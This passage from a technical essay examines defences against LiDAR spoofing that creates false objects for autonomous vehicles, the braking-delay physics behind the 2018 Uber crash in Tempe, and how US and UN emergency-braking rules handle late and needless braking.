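Separate tracks eliminated the false danger in this test, and on 135 scenes from nuScenes they reduced it from 57% to 1%. No other method here has such strong results against false objects that agree with the camera image. The researchers say in their introduction that safety-critical incidents stayed below 5% for all the attacks they tried, but their detailed results show a rate of 14% for an attack in which the software received earlier KITTI scans in reverse order, compared with 44% for the ordinary tracker.

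When an object disappeared from the LiDAR data, the ordinary tracker usually kept its track because the camera still detected it. Both defences missed about seven times as many real objects as the ordinary tracker in this test, as the last column shows. They treat any disagreement between the sensors as a sign of a false object and cannot distinguish between one sensor gaining an object and the other losing one. An attacker might therefore still make the vehicle ignore a real car, even if they cannot make it brake for a false one. Even without an attack, the design with separate tracks missed more real objects than the others, perhaps because the camera's distance estimates were sometimes too inaccurate to match the LiDAR's.

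Both designs use only cameras and LiDAR. Radar could replace the camera's estimated distance with a measured one, which should allow a stricter comparison with fewer wrong rejections.

### Another vehicle's view

A roadside laser usually hits only one vehicle's LiDAR, so its false points should be absent from the scans of nearby vehicles. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) use this to check detected objects in *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks*. For each object, the software marks the area that the object occupies or hides and requests neighbouring vehicles' scans of that area. If a neighbour has a clear view and its LiDAR shows bare road there, the object is probably false. The comparison can also reveal a real obstacle that an attacker has hidden from one vehicle, and the software updates the area that the vehicle must avoid.

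In a CARLA simulation, the method correctly identified each of the three types of attack the researchers considered, and the vehicle avoided an obstacle and reached its destination. Unlike the tests on recordings, this one included the vehicle's response. But the researchers assume at most one attack at a time and at most one LiDAR under laser attack. They also assume that no object overlaps the area hidden by another, which is often false in dense traffic.

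On a real road, the vehicles would also need consistent estimates of their positions. If a neighbouring vehicle's heading estimate is off by 1°, it places an object 30 metres away about half a metre to one side. If its scan arrives 0.1 seconds late, a car moving at 15 metres per second has travelled 1.5 metres by then. The method includes a margin for measurement noise and for the spacing between LiDAR points, but delays and position errors would require a wider one, which would make it harder to prove that a place is empty.

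The comparison helps only if another equipped vehicle is nearby with a clear view. It also creates a weakness, because a nearby vehicle that sends false scans could make a real car look false. The false car at the intersection would suit this method, since cars waiting on the other arms would probably have had a view of the empty road.

### Informed attackers and moving vehicles

A defence may work only as long as attackers don't know about it. CARLO's developers tested it against attacks designed with knowledge of their method, and the attacks failed. Such tests cover only the strategies that the developers think of. Hallyburton and colleagues later placed false objects behind real cars, and nearly all of them got past CARLO, although this attack required no knowledge of the defence.

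Hau and colleagues considered an attacker who knows about Shadow-Catcher and adds points to a real object's shadow so that the object would be rejected. The attack failed with up to 200 added points. They did not adapt false objects to get past the shadow check. Hallyburton and colleagues kept the attack settings fixed in their test of separate scores and separate tracks, and they note that an attacker who adjusted them could do better. An attacker who knew that the software compares camera and LiDAR tracks might try to mislead both sensors, which would be much harder on a real road.

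CARLO, Shadow-Catcher and the two track-based designs all ran on recorded data. No vehicle braked in these tests, so we don't know how many needless stops the defences would have prevented. That number depends partly on how quickly a defence rejects a false track, because a rejection after the brakes have come on can shorten the stop but not prevent the jolt.

*MirrorGuard* (2026) comes closer to measuring needless stops. Its filter removes the false LiDAR points created by a mirror, before the detector groups them into an object. Autoware's tracker, combined with a simple method for grouping points, held the false object on the vehicle's path in 41 of 85 scans without the filter and in one with it. In closed-loop drives, where the vehicle's braking affects what its sensors record next, the paper's reference attack caused no needless stops or rear-end collisions when the filter was on.

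*MirrorGuard* checks points rather than tracks, and a filter designed for mirrors may not remove points that a laser adds directly. The filter could still be useful without an attacker if it also prevented stops for ordinary reflections.

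## The cost of braking too late

The simplest protection against false tracks is to wait for more readings before braking. If the object is real, however, the vehicle keeps getting closer while it waits. At 54 km/h, it travels 15 metres every second.

Suppose a stationary obstacle is 20 metres ahead and the vehicle can brake at 8 metres per second squared. It reaches the obstacle at a speed of

√(v² − 2a(d − v·t))

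where v is the initial speed, a the deceleration, d the distance and t the delay before braking. If the number under the root is negative, the vehicle stops in time.

| Delay | Distance left for braking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 m | Stops 5.9 m short |
| 0.5 s | 12.5 m | Hits at 5 m/s (18 km/h) |
| 1 s | 5 m | Hits at 12 m/s (43 km/h) |

The second half-second of braking delay adds more energy to the impact than the first. With a delay of 0.5 seconds, the vehicle hits the obstacle with 11% of its original kinetic energy, and with a delay of one second, it hits with 64%.

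The longest delay that avoids a collision here is 0.4 seconds. At five readings a second, the third reading arrives at 0.4 seconds, so a tracker that requires three measurements uses up the whole margin. At ten readings a second, the vehicle would stop almost 3 metres short of the obstacle. An acceleration check that needs ten readings at five a second takes 1.8 seconds, during which the vehicle travels 27 metres. The vehicle would then avoid a collision only if it first detected the obstacle at least 41 metres away.

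### Five seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the software did.

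The radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the SUV was travelling at 71 km/h. Over the next four seconds, the software switched its classification of her several times between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. After each change, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path. It then treated her as stationary or, if the classification lasted a little longer, assumed that she would travel along the next lane as a vehicle or cyclist would. Neither prediction put her in the SUV's path. The software also did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

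This was a false track of a real person. Unlike most of the false tracks in the earlier sections, it kept the system from predicting a real collision rather than making it predict one that would not happen.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the woman was partly in the SUV's lane, and the software planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, it predicted she would be fully in the way. Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or changing deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, it held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber told investigators it had added this pause because it was concerned about false alarms.

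The software did not sound an alert when the pause began. When the pause ended, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. So the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The SUV hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

### How much the pause mattered

Judging by the recorded speeds, the SUV was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the software recognised the emergency. The table estimates how fast it would have been going at the point of impact if it had started braking at once. The SUV was already slowing at about 1 metre per second squared for a turn ahead.

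| Braking from 1.2 s before impact | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| As recorded | 17 m/s (63 km/h) |
| Up to 7 m/s², increasing by 5 m/s³ (Uber's limits at the time) | about 14 m/s (50 km/h) |
| Up to 7 m/s², increasing by 20 m/s³ (Uber's later limit) | about 10 m/s (35 km/h) |
| 7 m/s² immediately | about 8 m/s (28 km/h) |

Removing the pause alone would have reduced the speed by only about a fifth, because the system limited how quickly braking could build up, and that build-up would have taken most of the remaining time. The limit makes the ride comfortable, but it is hard to justify in an emergency.

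The failure to predict the woman's path caused a much longer delay. Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which could predict that a pedestrian would cross between crosswalks. The software recognised her from 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. A car travelling at 20 metres per second can stop within 80 metres by decelerating at 2.5 metres per second squared. But this was the company's own simulation of a crash it had already studied, so it is weak evidence of how the new software would handle other pedestrians.

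### The causes the Board found

The Board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, not the lost motion history or the pause. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about a third of the time the SUV was moving, including five of the last six seconds. The Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact.

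The Board listed several contributing factors. Uber had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its operators poorly and done too little to keep them attentive. The pedestrian, who was impaired by drugs, had crossed outside a crosswalk. Arizona had not sufficiently overseen automated vehicle testing.

In separate findings on the software, the Board concluded that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from its known limitations, and that testing was more dangerous because the software would not brake hard when a crash was unavoidable. The Board was less critical of the pause, which it thought might be technically reasonable in a system under development. But it objected that the pause removed a layer of protection, particularly because the software also would not brake to soften an impact.

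Uber had some reason to worry about needless braking. In the 18 months or so before the Tempe crash, its test vehicles were in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 25 of these, another vehicle hit the test vehicle from behind. The Board does not report how many followed hard braking.

Uber had also disabled Volvo's own AEB while its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritise competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and direction, assuming ideal sensors. Its AEB would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of the 20 simulations, because the slower SUV gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, the impact speed fell below 10 mph (16 km/h). Braking can sometimes prevent a collision with a moving person even when the vehicle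 can no longer stop in time.

After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's system active, retained an object's motion history when its classification changed, and removed the pause in stages. It reported no increase in hard braking for false emergencies. This is encouraging, but Uber tested at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so the result does not show that the pause was unnecessary at 45 mph.

### The American braking standard

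The US standard for AEB, FMVSS 127, tests for both late and needless braking. In its response to carmakers' petitions, NHTSA (2024) states that AEB must work at speeds between 10 and 145 km/h for a vehicle ahead and between 10 and 73 km/h for a pedestrian. In track tests at up to 100 km/h, the car must not touch the target. The standard does not prescribe how hard or how early the car must brake.

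The car has to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle without help from the driver, at speeds of up to 80 km/h (22 metres per second). At that top speed, if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 31 metres to stop and must start braking at least 1.4 seconds before the predicted impact. If it started half a second later, it would hit the vehicle at 13 metres per second (48 km/h).

Another test starts with both vehicles travelling at 80 km/h, as little as 12 metres apart, before the one in front brakes. If it brakes at 5 metres per second squared and the test car can brake at 8, the test car has 1.3 seconds to respond, according to the following-distance formula used earlier. Taking five readings at five a second uses 0.8 seconds of that, which leaves little time for further checks.

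There are two tests for needless braking. In one, the car drives over the steel plate described earlier, and in the other it passes between two parked cars. The limit on added braking in both tests is 0.25 g (about 2.5 metres per second squared). Neither test includes a vehicle that appears to be moving towards the car.

Carmakers asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h, or to let a car pass if it succeeded in, for example, five of seven runs. NHTSA refused both requests. A manufacturer that is unsure of passing therefore has a strong incentive to make its system brake earlier, and only the two false-activation tests discourage it from braking too early. The standard also bans a switch whose only purpose is to turn AEB off, so drivers cannot use one to escape phantom braking.

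The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group, argued that the no-contact requirement was impractical. Only one vehicle in NHTSA's 2023 tests had avoided contact at every speed and scenario, and even that one had failed some runs. NHTSA replied that this vehicle cost less than the market average and that the technology was improving quickly. In IIHS tests, the share of vehicles that always avoided a stationary target at 70 km/h had risen from 10% for the 2023 model year to 56% for 2024.

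The Alliance also pointed to tests of three vehicles in which the time-to-impact at the start of braking varied by at least 0.15 seconds. At 80 km/h, a vehicle travels 3.3 metres in 0.15 seconds. If every run must succeed, a manufacturer has to allow for this variation, and the obvious way is to brake even earlier.

### From 2029 to 2031

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. Small manufacturers would have until September 2032. The agency said the technology had not progressed as much as expected. In preliminary tests, cars from the 2025 model year had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speeds and in low light. NHTSA wants to give manufacturers time to make the systems reliable before they become mandatory.

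Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of consumer groups and insurers, objected the same day. Its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. The alliance argued that the original 2029 deadline gave manufacturers more than five years to comply, and that 90% of new cars already had some form of AEB. It found the decision especially hard to understand because the government was speeding up the introduction of automated vehicles, which also rely on automatic braking.

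The 90% figure is not a strong argument, because many of those systems only had to meet a voluntary commitment much weaker than the standard. NHTSA itself noted in 2024 that the vast majority of deaths and injuries occurred above 40 km/h, beyond the speeds the commitment covered. It estimated that the standard would save at least 362 lives a year. Some cars will improve without a legal requirement, so the delay would cause fewer additional deaths than that in each of the two years, but it would still cause some.

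NHTSA's published reasons for the proposal concern cars that fail to avoid a collision. The agency asks for data on needless braking but cites no evidence that it has become more common, so the proposal provides little information about phantom braking.

### The United Nations rules

Many countries outside the United States apply UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020), which covers emergency braking in cars and vans. It requires the system to command a deceleration of at least 5 metres per second squared in an emergency and includes scenarios for false reactions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, the original scenarios came from a regulation for heavy vehicles on highways, and nobody had verified that they suited light vehicles in towns.

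GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* dates a revision of these scenarios to September 2021. In one revised scenario, the car turns at a junction in front of an oncoming car that has stopped to make its own turn. In another, the car follows a vehicle that turns off the road. These scenarios are more like false tracks than a steel plate is, because the software has to predict correctly where real vehicles will go. The discussion continues, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 152* lists a French paper on false activation from September 2025.

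UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without constant supervision by the driver. It has an explicit rule for a slower vehicle that cuts in. The automated car must avoid a collision if the time-to-impact, when the other vehicle has crossed the lane marking by 0.3 metres, is greater than

v/(2·6) + 0.35

where v is the closing speed in metres per second and the result is in seconds. The 6 stands for braking at 6 metres per second squared. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the limit is 1.18 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of just under 12 metres.

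The rule applies only if the other vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that point. Adding the 0.35 seconds in the formula gives the software just over a second to recognise the cut-in and brake. At five readings a second, that allows about five readings, enough to estimate sideways speed to within about 0.3 metres per second with the sensor assumed earlier. A system designed for this rule has to respond quickly to apparent sideways motion, which also makes it harder to reject a false track of a parked car pulling out.

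Regulation 157 also includes a test for needless braking. The car must not brake harder than 5 metres per second squared for an object it can safely drive over, such as a manhole cover.

### No test with a deliberate false signal

None of these braking tests includes a deliberate false signal. The targets are physical objects, and the false-reaction scenarios involve ordinary things that could cause sensing or prediction errors. NHTSA rejected a petition to include radio communication between vehicles in the American standard, so the standard doesn't cover false messages either.

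Cybersecurity rules cover part of this gap. UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to identify threats, reduce the risks and test their countermeasures before a vehicle type can be approved. Its list of threats includes false radio messages that simulate many vehicles on the road. But the regulation does not require a driving test with a false LiDAR or radar object, or limit how hard a car may brake for one. In the United States, NHTSA's 2022 guidance mentions LiDAR and radar spoofing but is voluntary.

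A car could therefore pass every braking test described here and still make an emergency stop for a false wall. Approval under the cybersecurity regulation should make some attacks harder, but it does not show how often one car brakes needlessly compared with another.

### Braking gently while checking

A vehicle can slow a little while it collects more readings, then brake fully or release the brakes. In the table, the obstacle is again 20 metres ahead of a vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second. After the check, the vehicle brakes at 8 metres per second squared.

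| Response during the check | 0.5 s check | 1 s check |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed | Hits at 5.0 m/s | Hits at 12.0 m/s |
| Eases off, slowing at 1 m/s² | Hits at 2.9 m/s | Hits at 10.4 m/s |
| Brakes gently at 2.4 m/s² | Stops 0.9 m short | Hits at 7.7 m/s |

If the track turns out to be false, one second of gentle braking has slowed the vehicle by 2.4 metres per second (9 km/h). If the driver behind slows by the same amount 1.5 seconds later, the gap shrinks by 3.6 metres, compared with 22.5 metres if both vehicles brake to a stop. Gentle braking is therefore justified at a much lower probability that the object is real than hard braking. A deceleration of 2.4 metres per second squared is also just within the limit in the American false-activation tests.

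Gentle braking might have helped in Tempe. Suppose the SUV had slowed at 2 metres per second squared from 2.6 seconds before impact, when the software first classified the woman as a bicycle. By the time the software detected the emergency, the SUV would have been travelling at 17 metres per second with about 24 metres left. Stopping in that distance would have required braking at a little over 6 metres per second squared, within Uber's limit of 7. The limit on how quickly braking could increase would still have kept the SUV from stopping in time, but it would have reached her later and much more slowly.

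These are calculations, and there are few measured results. Volvo's simulation supports the idea that slowing early lets a pedestrian get clear, but it modelled emergency rather than gentle braking and did not count needless activations. A useful test would apply the same graded response to real and false objects, with another vehicle following.

Such a test would also have to include ordinary traffic. A vehicle that slowed at 2 metres per second squared for 1.4 seconds whenever it detected a bicycle in the next lane would lose 10 km/h each time and would soon exasperate drivers behind. In Tempe, the software kept changing its classification of the same object. That was a more specific warning sign, and would have been a sensible reason to slow down even before identifying the object.
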